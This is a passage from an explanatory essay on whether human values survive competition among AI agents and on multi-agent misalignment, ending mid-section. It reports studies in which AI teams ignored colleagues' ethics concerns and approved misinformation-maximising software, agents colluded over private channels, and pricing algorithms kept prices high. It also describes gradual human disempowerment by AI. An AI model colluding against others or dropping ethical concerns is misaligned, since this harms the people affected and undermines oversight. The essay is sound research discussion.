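Agreement won't help if a rival enjoys the race. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn the whole thing to reach the next one 1% faster. The baker wouldn't do that, since she wants galaxies for something. Even an AI that wanted paperclips would rather keep the galaxy, so the two of them could agree not to burn any. The locusts have no reason to sign. Nor would they agree to limit weapons, if they like building weapons.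 (Carlsmith later regretted the word "locust", because it makes these agents sound like vermin.)

As he admits, this test is slightly unfair. He can search every possible set of values for one that beats yours, and it would be astonishing if none did. That doesn't show that anybody will build such an agent, but milder versions are easy to imagine. A company may at first want money for some purpose and later want it for its own sake. An agent may be willing to cheat or to use methods that cause suffering, or may never ask whether they do. Each of these could be an advantage that someone with better values would refuse to copy.

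Liberal democracies have done well against dictatorships, and people sometimes take comfort from this. Carlsmith thinks a hundred years or so is a small sample for judging every possible way of running a society.

He believes the best futures would require somebody to prevent or limit this kind of competition, perhaps by forbidding anyone to create agents that value only growth. He also finds that frightening, because whoever enforced the ban would need great power and foresight, and might use them to stop people from experimenting, learning or having children with new ideas.

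### How a small disadvantage grows

A group with good values may be able to afford small sacrifices for a long time. How long depends on how often it makes them. Suppose such people hold 90% of all resources and their rivals hold 10%. Each round, the good group spends 1% of its holdings on things that its rivals do without, such as holidays and bread for the shelter. It therefore ends every round with 99% of what it would have had if it had grown as fast as they did. After n rounds, the ratio of its holdings to theirs is 9 × 0.99ⁿ. The two sides are equal when this reaches 1, so

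n = ln 9 ÷ −ln 0.99 ≈ 219.

After about 437 rounds, the positions have reversed and the good group has 10%. The table shows how many rounds it takes for the good group to fall to half, for different starting shares and disadvantages.

| Starting share | Grows 0.1% less per round | Grows 1% less per round | Grows 10% less per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,196 | 219 | 21 |
| 99% | 4,593 | 457 | 44 |
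| 99.9% | 6,903 | 687 | 66 |

Raising a group's starting share from 90% to 99.9% cuts its rivals' share to a hundredth of what it was, but the group's majority lasts only about three times as long. Cutting the group's competitive disadvantage to a tenth makes the majority last ten times as long. People who want their values to survive should therefore care more about lasting disadvantages than about their starting share.

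While the whole economy grows, the good group may have more of everything each round even as its share shrinks. If it doesn't mind what its rivals do with the rest, it may have little to complain about. It has more reason to worry when there is nothing new left to claim, or when a stronger rival decides to take what it has.

Some of these calculations also assume more growth than is possible. If the economy doubles each round, 219 rounds would make it more than 10⁶⁵ times larger, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. After 100 doublings, the group that started with 90% and grew 1% less each round would still hold about 77%. If everyone then kept what they had, its share would stop falling.

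Christiano has this kind of limited loss in mind when he discusses the other things people want. In his example, the unaligned AI spends all its resources on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs. The AI then ends up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. He calls this a one-time advantage and suggests that the majority might win some of it back, for instance by taxing savers.

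But if humans reinvested only a tenth of their resources each round while the AI reinvested everything, the human lead would fall from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1 after one round and disappear after two. Dai objected that even a single loss might waste much of the universe's potential, if people would decide on reflection that they should have cared more about the long run. He is right that the loss could be serious, but losing 9% once leaves a group much better off than repeatedly losing 1%.

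### If defence is easier than attack

Whether losses stop depends partly on how hard it is to take things from other people. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk argued that Carlsmith was too worried about locusts because defenders will probably have the advantage in space. Places are far apart and hard to reach quickly, so whoever gets to one first could hold it by using a small part of its resources for defence. The commenter put the probability of this at about 80%. On that view, doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation.

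The 20% is an average of two very different cases. In the more likely case, people who care about good things keep nearly everything they reach first, and in the other they may lose nearly all of it. Nobody has fought a war between stars, and Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him who would win. Defenders could have difficulty because the most efficient structures in space might be large and unable to dodge, which would make them easy targets.

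The same commenter suggested two other ways to lose. A small group might set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy whatever it reached. The commenter thought there was about a 40% chance that somebody in our universe could do this, in which case controlling 99% of the resources wouldn't protect you from whoever controlled the other 1%. There might also be a race to launch probes, and anyone who stopped to think about what to do with the stars would start late. A good defence protects only the places you have already reached, so the baker's AI could be secure on Earth while rivals reached every other galaxy first.

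### Will competition ever stop shaping values?

Much thinking about AI assumes that competition will soon stop determining which values last. This could happen in two ways. A single AI might improve itself until nothing could challenge it, then pursue the same goals forever. Or many AIs might design their successors so well that each passed on its values exactly, so the initial mix of values would determine how the universe turned out. But if AIs keep competing and never pass on their values exactly, competition would continue to determine which values last, as it has throughout the history of life.

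The case for the third possibility starts with the observation that agents that love work and struggle will tend to beat agents that love pleasure. One answer, from Christiano, is that a sensible pleasure-lover can foresee this, work as hard as her rivals for as long as she has to, and enjoy herself afterwards.

However, her plan succeeds only if whoever collects the reward still wants to enjoy it. By then she may have rebuilt her mind many times or handed her affairs to successors, and at every step she has to check that the new mind or successor still shares her values. A rival that would accept any successor can skip these checks and use each new design as soon as it works.

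People already make sacrifices for this sort of caution. Some give money to charity while they are young because they're afraid they won't want to later, and some religious people avoid learning things that might disturb their faith. Governments have had the same problem with colonies, which often broke away. But a country that founded colonies recklessly might still end up with far more influence than one that founded none to avoid the risk.

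Agents that cared nothing about their successors would also lose out, because agents that make successors like themselves will have more descendants like themselves. Competition would favour moderate caution, though the most competitive level would change with circumstances. Quick, careless agents would gain most near new territory or a new kind of technology. Careful agents would lose less by waiting where others had already claimed everything.

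An AI might avoid all this if it kept its goals in a separate part of its mind and copied that part unchanged into every successor. Current AI systems aren't built that way, and even if they were, a cleverer successor might understand the same goals differently. AIs won't die of old age and may be able to inspect one another's minds, which should help them keep their values stable. But they will be able to modify their own minds much more than people can.

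How long minds can keep being improved seems to matter a great deal. An improved mind has to be checked, but an exact digital copy does not, because it is the same as the original. If minds reach a point where nobody can improve them much, careful agents will no longer be at a disadvantage, and the values that have survived until then may last. On this view, competition would eventually stop shaping values, though perhaps only after a very long time.

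People can take continued competition seriously without thinking it the most likely outcome. In one careful version of the case, its probability is at least 30%. The economist Robin Hanson sounds more certain. He said on The Not Unreasonable Podcast that competition would mostly remain strong, and that it was one of the most robust things to rely on when predicting strange worlds.

If he's right, any plan that requires an AI to win a long contest before serving human values is unlikely to work. This includes running Yudkowsky's extrapolation of humanity's wishes on an AI that has to compete with rivals. But an AI fixated on making paperclips would also find it harder to fill the universe with them, because keeping its goal unchanged would put it at the same disadvantage. The winners might be more like an alien species, with varied values that nobody chose. One rough guess is that such a future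 would be, on average, a tenth as good as one in which humans stay in control.

The starting point could still matter in such a world. Humans have inherited bodily features and habits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition since then. We can reasonably hope that some of the values we start with will also survive long competition, but we can't know which ones.

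### Emulations for hire

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes in detail what competition might do to uploaded people. He imagines an economy run by emulations, or "ems", most of which think much faster than humans. They live in a few dense, hot cities, spend their time in virtual reality and work most of it for wages close to subsistence. Most are copies made for a short task and then deleted.

Wages are low because workers are easy to copy. Suppose a computer that runs a copy of the baker costs $1 an hour and employers will pay her $20. Whoever owns the computer makes $19 an hour, so other people will buy computers and run more bakers until the wage falls to just above $1. If she refused to be copied at that wage, employers would copy somebody else. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Hanson said that most people in history, and most animals, have lived near subsistence, so our prosperity is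 the exception.

How generous an em (an emulated human mind) can be depends heavily on how close its wages are to subsistence. Bayesian Investor (2016), in a review of *The Age of Em*, asked whether Hanson meant wages 50% above subsistence or 1% above. An em that earned 50% more than it needed could still give a little to charity, but at 1% above, almost any generosity could put it out of business.

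According to Reason's review *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects about 1,000 people to supply the originals for nearly all ems, with billions or even trillions of copies in each of the largest clans. If employers chose them from 8 billion people, they would take one person in 8 million. Even if every copy kept its original's values exactly, the population could end up with values quite unlike humanity's because of whom employers chose to copy.

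Hanson often reasons that ems will behave as humans do because they are copies of humans. A reviewer at Econlib (2016) thought that the kind of people employers would choose to copy undermined much of the book. Employers would have every reason to pick the most "robot-like" people they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any private life who would serve without complaint, so we could infer little about ems from how ordinary people behave.

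A comment on *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion of a later chapter of Bostrom's book, suggests that employers wouldn't need anyone so selfless. They would only need people who agree to be copied and to have the copies work for low wages. If many people would agree, employers would hardly have to select at all. Some egoists might agree without asking what would happen to the copies, because they don't think of a copy as themselves. Such a person would be an unpleasant ancestor for a trillion workers, each of whom would find that it was the one making the sacrifice.

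According to *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom thinks artificial minds might eventually lose consciousness if some other kind of mind earned more. They might also outsource so much of their thinking that little would distinguish one from another. If such minds replaced humans, Earth could have an advanced civilisation with nobody there to benefit from it. He warns that good things that evolved in the past may not survive selection under new conditions.

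Hanson thinks people reject a future of emulations too quickly, and compares those who do to parents who disown their children for betraying the family's values. He has a point. A hard-working emulation with friends and a sense of purpose may have a life worth living, and plenty of people have lived contentedly on very little. But the comparison assumes that our successors would be conscious, as children are, so it doesn't address the possibility that competition would remove experience altogether.

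### Firms that build new kinds of mind

Emulations may not win this contest even after selection. In the discussion under *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a commenter asked which of two imagined firms would win. Firm A uses only uploaded humans. Firm B builds minds from scratch. These minds can hold a million items in working memory instead of about seven, split into several personalities and merge again, do advanced mathematics by intuition, and write complicated software on the first attempt.

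Bayesian Investor noticed a milder version of the problem. Hanson's predictions depend on how far anyone can modify an emulated brain. If small adjustments could make an emulated bonobo smarter than any human, the resulting world would be much harder to analyse. Bayesian Investor still thought it sensible to understand Hanson's world first.

Wyeth named several ways in which Firm A could win. The law might forbid reckless modifications. Emulations might learn to improve themselves with almost no alignment tax, so a modest early lead might be enough for Firm A. Firms might lose much of their power, or emulations might become intelligent enough to coordinate. A small team of early emulations might also take decisive action before Firm B got started. He thought the emulations themselves could work out which of these it would be.

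Most of these are ways to stop or limit the competition. Only the second is an attempt to win it, and it requires the tax to be very small. Reason reports that Hanson expects the em economy to double at least once a month, while the human economy takes about 15 years to double. If Firm A and others like it started with 90% of the market and grew 10% less than their rivals in each doubling, they would lose their majority after 21 doublings, or less than two years. With a 1% disadvantage, they would still have about 88% at that point. So an emulation that is nearly as competitive as its rivals might keep its position long enough to arrange something better, while one that is clearly less competitive would have to do so very quickly.

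Wyeth also thinks many customers would trust their own emulations more than they trust ChatGPT, and would give them more computers to run on. That preference could offset a tax that stayed the same size, but he admits the real one is probably larger. The preference would also help only in work where customers care who does it, and most people buying software or steel just want it to be good and cheap.

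### Did competition give us our values?

A more optimistic argument is that humans competed intensely as they evolved and still came to care about one another, which suggests that good values can survive competition.

Competition does not always make everything the same. Many species of plankton compete for the same sunlight in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced all the others. When a species becomes very common, anything that can eat it, infect it or avoid competing with it does better, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Something similar happens in human politics, where people tend to band together against anyone who seems about to take over.

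Working together is also a good way to compete. A group whose members trust each other can beat people who fight alone, so evolution has favoured affection and loyalty. Anger and even envy may help too, because they make people punish cheats and resist anyone who gains too much power. Other mammals have some of the same feelings. Societies later turned these instincts into ideals such as honour, charity and justice, and taught them to children. Competing AIs might have reasons to develop something similar.

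For this to happen, the AIs would need roughly equal power, so that none could give orders to the rest. They would have to gain more from trade than from fighting, meet each other repeatedly and remember who cheated. They would also need to be unable to calculate every consequence, since a rule such as "don't steal" is useful mainly to somebody who can't work out exactly when stealing would benefit them. Some AIs may not meet these conditions. If they could read one another's minds, they might cooperate better than people do and have no need for a sense of honour. If they could merge, there might be no separate individuals left to be loyal to.

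An important objection is that a clever agent could get the benefits of cooperating with others without caring about them. Real friendship means caring about your friend even when you have nothing to gain. People usually drop a useful habit once it stops being useful, as a child stops asking her parents for lifts once she can drive. If an AI is friendly only because friendliness is useful to it, it can stop in the same way.

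Even if the objection is right, competition can produce real friendship, as it did in humans. But humans feel friendship because evolution gave them the feeling, not because they worked out that it would be good for them. Perhaps evolution did this because their ancestors weren't clever enough to calculate all the benefits. An AI that can calculate them may never need the feeling. The argument from evolution also applies only to the path that evolution happened to take. Other social animals could have become intelligent with quite different instincts, and their values might seem very strange to us.

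Some defenders of the hopeful argument accept much of this. They claim only that competition can produce goodness under the right conditions, as it did at least once. Even under those conditions, the AIs might care only about one another. People have been fairly good at cooperating with others who could help or hurt them, and much worse at caring about pigs and chickens, which can't trade with us or punish us.

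## If every AI serves its own user faithfully, does society do well?

A group of AIs can produce a result that none of their users wants, even if every AI keeps its user's values and none of those values is bad. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three rival AI booking systems have learned to reserve tables their users may never need, because this makes each user more certain of getting a seat. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing systems raise prices because demand seems high. Although each system meets its own objective perfectly, hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables sit empty in fully booked restaurants.

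### Two bakeries on one street

Suppose the baker has a rival across the street, and each of them has an AI that sets her opening hours. Both would like Sundays off, but if only one shop opens on Sunday, it takes customers from the other. The table gives both owners' scores for each outcome, with the baker's first. The scores count both money and rest.

| | Rival closes | Rival opens |
|---|---|---|
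| Baker closes | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| Baker opens | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

If the rival closes, the baker's AI gets her 12 by opening and 10 by closing. If the rival opens, it gets her 7 by opening and 5 by closing. So the baker's AI opens her shop whatever the rival does. The rival's AI reasons the same way, and both women work Sundays and score 7, when each could have had 10 if both had closed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither AI has misunderstood its owner, and a cleverer one would open too, because nothing it could do alone would get its owner more.

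The result depends on what the owners value. Suppose each cares about the other's score w times as much as her own. If the rival closes, closing is worth 10 + 10w to the baker and opening is worth 12 + 5w, so she prefers to close if w is above 0.4. The threshold is the same if the rival opens. Perfectly transferring the owners' values to their AIs would therefore give both women their Sundays off only if each cares this much about the other.

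Selfish owners could also both keep their shops closed on Sundays if they expect to remain neighbours. Each AI could stay closed until the other cheats by opening, then open every Sunday after that. Cheating then gains 2 points once and loses 3 points on every later Sunday. If p is the chance, each week, that there will be another Sunday, cheating has no advantage when 3p/(1 − p) is at least 2, or p is at least 0.4. This arrangement is easy for two shops that can see each other's doors, but much harder for thousands of strangers who can't tell who cheated.

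But the customers may want fresh bread on Sundays, in which case the bakers' cooperation would hurt them. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. An agreement between faithful AIs can help their users out of a dilemma, harm everyone else, or do both.

### Why alignment might not add up

Großmann argues that this is a general problem. He claims that aligning each AI system wouldn't be enough to keep society safe, because a group made of aligned parts may not be aligned as a whole.

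He begins with how an AI changes the world it acts on. In 2018 Danielle Ensign and colleagues studied predictive policing, in which a program sends more police to areas with more recorded crime. More police record more crime, so the program sends still more of them. This feedback can keep escalating even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. The example illustrates feedback well, but it is weaker evidence that perfect value transfer isn't enough, because an AI that shared a sensible officer's aims and understood how the records came about would correct for the feedback.

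Großmann also thinks small amounts of acceptable help can have large effects. A group of hackers might abandon a target because they don't know its software. An AI could explain the software, read some logs and adapt some old code. Each of those requests could be innocent, yet the combined help might make the attack possible. An AI with the baker's values would refuse if it knew the hackers' plan, but it may see only one request, and another AI may have answered the rest.

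Many institutions also depend on some tasks taking effort. Suppose a planning office can read 200 letters a month, and 100 people in the town usually care enough to write. If everyone's AI can write an excellent letter in a second, the office might receive 5,000. Every letter could be honest and every AI faithful to its user, but the office couldn't read most of them. This is much closer to the problem of the two bakeries, because better values in each AI wouldn't obviously help when every resident has a good reason to write.

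Researchers could respond by trying to align whole groups of AIs. Großmann calls this an important extension but says it concedes his point, because a group wouldn't need a separate guarantee if the guarantee for its members also covered the group. The group will then meet other groups, human institutions and new incentives, and somebody will have to establish alignment again.

Großmann answers objections to this part of his argument. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", whose effects depend on the people and institutions that use it. Großmann agrees, but says that institutions also adapt to new abilities and incentives, and can create new dangers by doing so. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues have proposed training agents to avoid side effects by preserving their ability to do other tasks later. Großmann thinks this is much harder in an open society than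 in a controlled test. It would be hard in the bakery example, because a bakery opens on Sunday to take its rival's customers.

Others might object that alignment is supposed to prevent catastrophes, not minor harms such as a bad evening out. Großmann replies that we can't always identify a catastrophe in advance, because small changes can grow, interact and cross thresholds. That is true, but he doesn't show how often this happens. His argument establishes that P(G | T), the probability of a good outcome given a perfect transfer, is less than 1, but gives little indication of whether that probability is 0.95 or 0.2.

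### Experiments with groups of AIs

Großmann supports his claim with several experiments on groups of language models. The most realistic is by Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the same 12 tasks to single AI agents and to teams of agents that ran on the same model.

In ten tasks, a team of AI managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and then wrote a proposal advising a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. For example, one client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that a real lender had once pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views. The other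 decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

Language models graded the proposals on business value and on respect for the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business value but 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but without the refusals the gap was still 2.27. Human raters, working independently of the models' grades, read 74 proposals and also rated the teams' work less ethical, with an average of 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

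The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with a broad role worried about ethics, but those that only had to make financial projections or search the web didn't. When an agent raised a concern by email, its colleagues often ignored the concern and then stopped writing to the agent. In one of the software runs, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation, and the colleague did, although it had built a more balanced system itself.

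Shen and colleagues then repeated the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The gaps below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to clients | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With the newer model, the gap almost disappeared in two of the three settings, so much of it seems to have come from faults in the older model that better training could remove. In the third, single agents and teams became more ethical by the same amount, so the gap remained. OpenAI's GPT models showed little or no gap, but GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics with or without colleagues, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. All the agents in a team also served the same client, so they resemble a firm where fairly decent employees each assume that somebody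 else is looking after the ethics, more than they resemble the two bakeries.

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would abandon their own opinions to follow a majority. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opposed opinions, on topics ranging from immigration policy to cats and dogs. A typical run had 50 agents. At each step, they showed one randomly chosen agent what all the others supported and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and had to reply with only an opinion.

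Let m be the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion fits a simple formula for almost all models and topics:

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures how much it favours the first opinion to begin with. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours.

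An agent with β = 2 and a bias of h = 0.1 chooses its favoured opinion 60% of the time when the others are evenly split, but less than 6% of the time when 45 of 50 oppose that opinion. If a large majority of a group of such agents starts with the opposing opinion, the group stays there, with about 96% supporting an opinion that each would be more likely to reject if the group were evenly split. For β = 2, the group can get stuck like this whenever the bias is smaller than about 0.27. If the bias is larger, the group returns to the opinion its members favour.

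Groups of agents running Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's models, can get stuck on more than 60% of the topics, compared with about 30% for the OpenAI model. Gemma agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on the first, but when 45 of the 50 started with the second, nearly every run ended with the second. The same model always settled on renewable energy over fossil fuels, however lopsided the start, and a Llama model never got stuck on the gender question. De Marzo and colleagues could also tip a group deliberately by adding 35 agents that never changed their opinion. The group kept its new opinion after those agents were removed. They say that on some topics, stubborn agents making up less than 10% of a group would be enough to tip it.

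"Aligned" here means only that an agent follows its model's own preference, which could be a preference for dogs. An agent that knows nothing except what 49 others think also has some reason to agree with them. But people conform too, and a faithful copy of the baker would inherit her tendency to go along with a crowd. If millions of people used such copies, their opinions might depend on who spoke first.

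The third experiment tested agents with a shared goal. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents jobs such as dividing up the work on a software project or arranging patients' treatment across several hospitals. In some runs they also gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that the pair use it against the others. They ran each version ten times with each of 19 models.

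A language model rated how collusive the conversations were, from 0 to 5, and the private channel raised the average rating by 0.51. The pair's advantage at the others' expense rose by 0.31 on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could well be zero. The pair gained some advantage with 11 of the 19 models, which is about what chance would produce. Großmann says that private communication can lead agents to pursue conflicting goals and reduce the group's performance, but that talk of collusion doesn't always lead to action. These results support his second claim much better than his first.

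Even the talk may be less sinister than it sounds. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent tells its partner that it will take a job making posters and suggests that the partner do something else to avoid duplicating work. Most of us would call that teamwork. A follow-up with 50 runs of GPT-4.1-mini did find a significant advantage for the pair, but Nakamura and colleagues chose that model because it had already shown a large advantage, and they call the result exploratory.

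Großmann acknowledges that these studies define alignment differently and that none of them shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they met. So we can't learn from them whether a group of perfectly faithful AIs would go wrong. They show that current safety training in one agent often fails to protect a group, which matters to anyone about to deploy one. The two bakeries are better evidence about perfect transfer than any of the experiments, because the bad result in that case follows from faithful service itself.

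### When society stops needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a whole civilisation. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI rebels or suddenly becomes much more capable.

At present, they say, large social systems serve people fairly well. People influence these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems can't run without people and so have to treat them tolerably. We hardly notice this second kind of influence, since we have never seen a society without it.

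| System | Why it needs people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do the work and spend what they earn. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending | Money stops flowing to workers, so firms have less reason to make what people want |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, and ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out with them | AIs create, choose and spread ideas, so a harmful idea can outlive its human followers |
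| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and a public that mostly obeys the law willingly | A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to give citizens a say |

The change would start with firms. A firm that insisted on having people check every decision would be slower than its rivals and might go out of business. People would stop training for jobs that AI seemed likely to take, so employers would find fewer skilled people and turn to AI sooner. Owners and investors might do well for a while, and governments could support everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder result relative disempowerment, in which people are richer than ever but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford to live.

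Culture could follow a similar path. People already turn to AI for patience and affection that they can't easily get from one another, and it may eventually supply most of their news, stories and advice. That could also change what they want. Human art might flourish yet lose most of its influence on where the culture goes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are livelier than ever but have little influence on the countries around them.

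These changes would also reinforce one another. If people tried to protect their jobs by law, firms that had grown rich from AI could spend money to change the law and public opinion, and would then grow richer. This is why Kulveit and colleagues don't expect one healthy system to rescue the others. They say that aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption. A long halt in progress would give institutions more time to adapt, but the scenario doesn't require sudden jumps in ability.

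Faithful assistants could speed this up. Suppose a town has 100 shops, and an AI could replace one employee in each and save the owner $10,000 a year. Each employee spends $20,000 a year in the town, or $200 in every shop. For simplicity, count lost sales as lost profit. An owner who replaces her employee gains $10,000 and loses $200, so an AI that serves her financial interests will advise her to do it. If all 100 owners take the same advice, each saves $10,000 and loses $20,000 in sales. Every owner is $10,000 worse off, and 100 people have lost their jobs.

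The sums exaggerate the damage, because shops that sell less also buy less stock, and some of the employees would find other work. But the AI's advice was correct in every case. It would have been correct even if the owner also cared about the town, unless she cared enough to give up almost $10,000 a year to save each neighbour $200 and preserve one person's job. Some bakers would do that, but a hundred owners in a row probably wouldn't all do it.

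### Would loyal advisers warn us in time?

An obvious reply is that people with loyal and capable advisers would foresee this. The baker wants a good income this year, but she presumably also wants her children to have some say in the world when they grow up, and an AI with all her values would take this into account. Before advising her, it could tell her what would happen if everyone followed the same advice. It could also contact the other 99 owners' AIs and quickly draft an agreement with them.

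This reply has a lot of merit. Coordination has often failed because it was hard to negotiate agreements, check that people kept them and enforce them, and AI could make all of this much easier. People have also solved problems like this without AI, as many places have done with laws that close shops on Sundays.

Kulveit and colleagues consider a version of this reply without the loyal advisers. They answer that people would not necessarily manage to coordinate, because pressure in one system spreads to the others. Advisers would help people notice that, but if 99 owners kept their employees, the last one would still gain $9,800 by breaking the agreement. And even if the whole town kept its promise, shops in the next town could replace their staff and charge less.

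Some people would also gain from the change, including whoever sells the AI, and their advisers would be just as loyal and capable. The reply works best when almost everyone would lose, and less well when a rich minority would gain and can pay for better advice.

Timing matters as well, because workers can threaten to strike only while employers need them, and taxpayers can make demands only while the government needs their taxes. The same warning would help much less once neither the workers nor the taxes were needed. People may also become worse at judging the advice. Trivedi and colleagues describe a hospital where junior radiologists learn from scans that an AI has already marked, while senior ones lose their skills from lack of practice. The doctors then confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI learns from their confirmations. A town that had relied on excellent advisers for 20 years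 might have the same problem.

### Changing the rules

The two bakers could ask the town to fine any shop that opens on Sunday. A fine of 3 points would reduce the value of opening from 12 to 9 if the rival closes, and from 7 to 4 if the rival opens. Closing would then be better in both cases, since it is worth 10 if the rival closes and 5 if the rival opens. The same two selfish, faithful AIs would give their owners Sundays off without any change in the AIs' values.

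Some researchers therefore want to align institutions as well as AIs. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) calls for "co-aligning AI and institutions" with what it terms thick models of value. Trivedi and colleagues likewise want designers to treat institutions as part of the system from the start, because an AI can meet its specification and still take part in something harmful. Großmann proposes that developers and public bodies keep monitoring AI's effects on society and respond together, for instance when AI-written letters begin to overwhelm a planning office. He also wants whoever deploys an agent to remain identifiable and responsible for it.

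Researchers can test some of this before anyone relies on it. Großmann cites a proposal by Van Truong and colleagues to give AI agents a shared resource, such as computing power, and see whether rules, monitoring, penalties and repairs stop them from using it up. It is easier to find out whether a rule works in such a test than whether the right people made it. The Sunday fine, for example, suits the bakers, but customers might have voted against it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, institutions will also be losing their reasons to listen to people just when people most need to reform them.

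### Training AIs to cooperate

Developers could also change the AIs. Trivedi and colleagues object that most AI research treats the world as if it doesn't respond to what an AI does. Unlike a fixed test, diners, restaurants and rival booking systems change their behaviour when a system learns to beat them. The more a system exploits a pattern, the more reason everyone else has to break it. Trivedi and colleagues therefore want to test AI among people and programs that adapt to it, and to keep people able to make real choices. They use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society moves towards good arrangements and away from bad ones, which may include some competition.

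Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, also want researchers to study alignment in groups. They imagine AIs delivering medical aid after an earthquake on behalf of a charity, two governments and a transport company. All four want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep costs down. An AI would count as aligned only if it helped finish the job, respected everyone's different preferences and protected human well-being.

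That describes a good result better than it explains how to reach one. Carichon and colleagues admit that there may be no plan that satisfies everyone, and suggest looking for Pareto-optimal plans, which can't be changed to help one party without hurting another. In the bakery example, this rules out both shops opening, but it allows the baker to close every Sunday while her rival takes her customers, because any change that helped her would hurt the rival.

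An AI that had learned to always cooperate would leave the baker in that position, with a score of 5. She would do better with an AI that closes if it can confirm that the rival's AI will do the same. That would get her 10 instead of 7, so even a selfish owner would have a reason to want it. But two AIs that can reliably agree to close on Sundays can also reliably agree on the price of bread. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel significantly reduced collusion, and the town could audit the bakers' AIs too. The auditor would still have to decide which agreements were good for the town.

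## How could one AI act on the values of many people?

If the town let one AI make its decisions, nobody would have to audit deals between the bakers' AIs. But the AI would need an aggregation mechanism, a rule that turns many people's values into one set of decisions. Researchers in social choice theory study such rules, and the main rules give different results even in very simple cases.

Suppose the AI has to decide what to do with an empty plot beside the bakery. Plan X is a flour mill, and plan Y is a garden with a bread stall. Only the baker and her neighbour care which plan it chooses, and the AI knows both women's values perfectly.

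| | Baker | Neighbour | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (mill) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Y (garden) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

An AI that adds the scores builds the mill, while an AI that multiplies them plants the garden.

### Adding the scores

The first rule gives each person a weight and picks the option with the highest weighted sum, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …, where u is a person's score for the option and w is that person's weight. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that an AI must use a rule like this if four assumptions hold: each person judges gambles by their expected score (the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities), the AI does the same, everyone agrees on the probabilities, and the AI is indifferent between two options whenever every person is.

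An AI that multiplies final scores breaks the last assumption. Suppose it can either give both women 5 for certain or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Each woman expects 5 either way, so neither minds which it does. But the AI prefers the certain option, because its product is 25 and the product after the toss is always 0. You could reasonably side with the AI, since the toss is sure to leave one woman with nothing. If you do, you reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions, and his theorem gives you no reason to add the scores.

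The theorem also doesn't provide the weights. A person's choices between gambles leave the zero point and unit of her scores open, just as a temperature can be reported in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we triple all the neighbour's scores, they still describe the same preferences, but the mill now totals 13 and the garden 20, so the AI plants the garden. Giving her original scores three times the baker's weight would have the same effect, and any weight above 1.25 times the baker's would be enough.

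One remedy is to rescale each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. The mill and the garden then tie with a total of 1 each, as any two options do when two people disagree about which is better. But if the AI also considers leaving the plot empty, which is worth 0 to both women, the mill gets 1.2 and the garden gets 1.5. Adding an option that neither woman wanted makes the garden win.

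### Multiplying the gains

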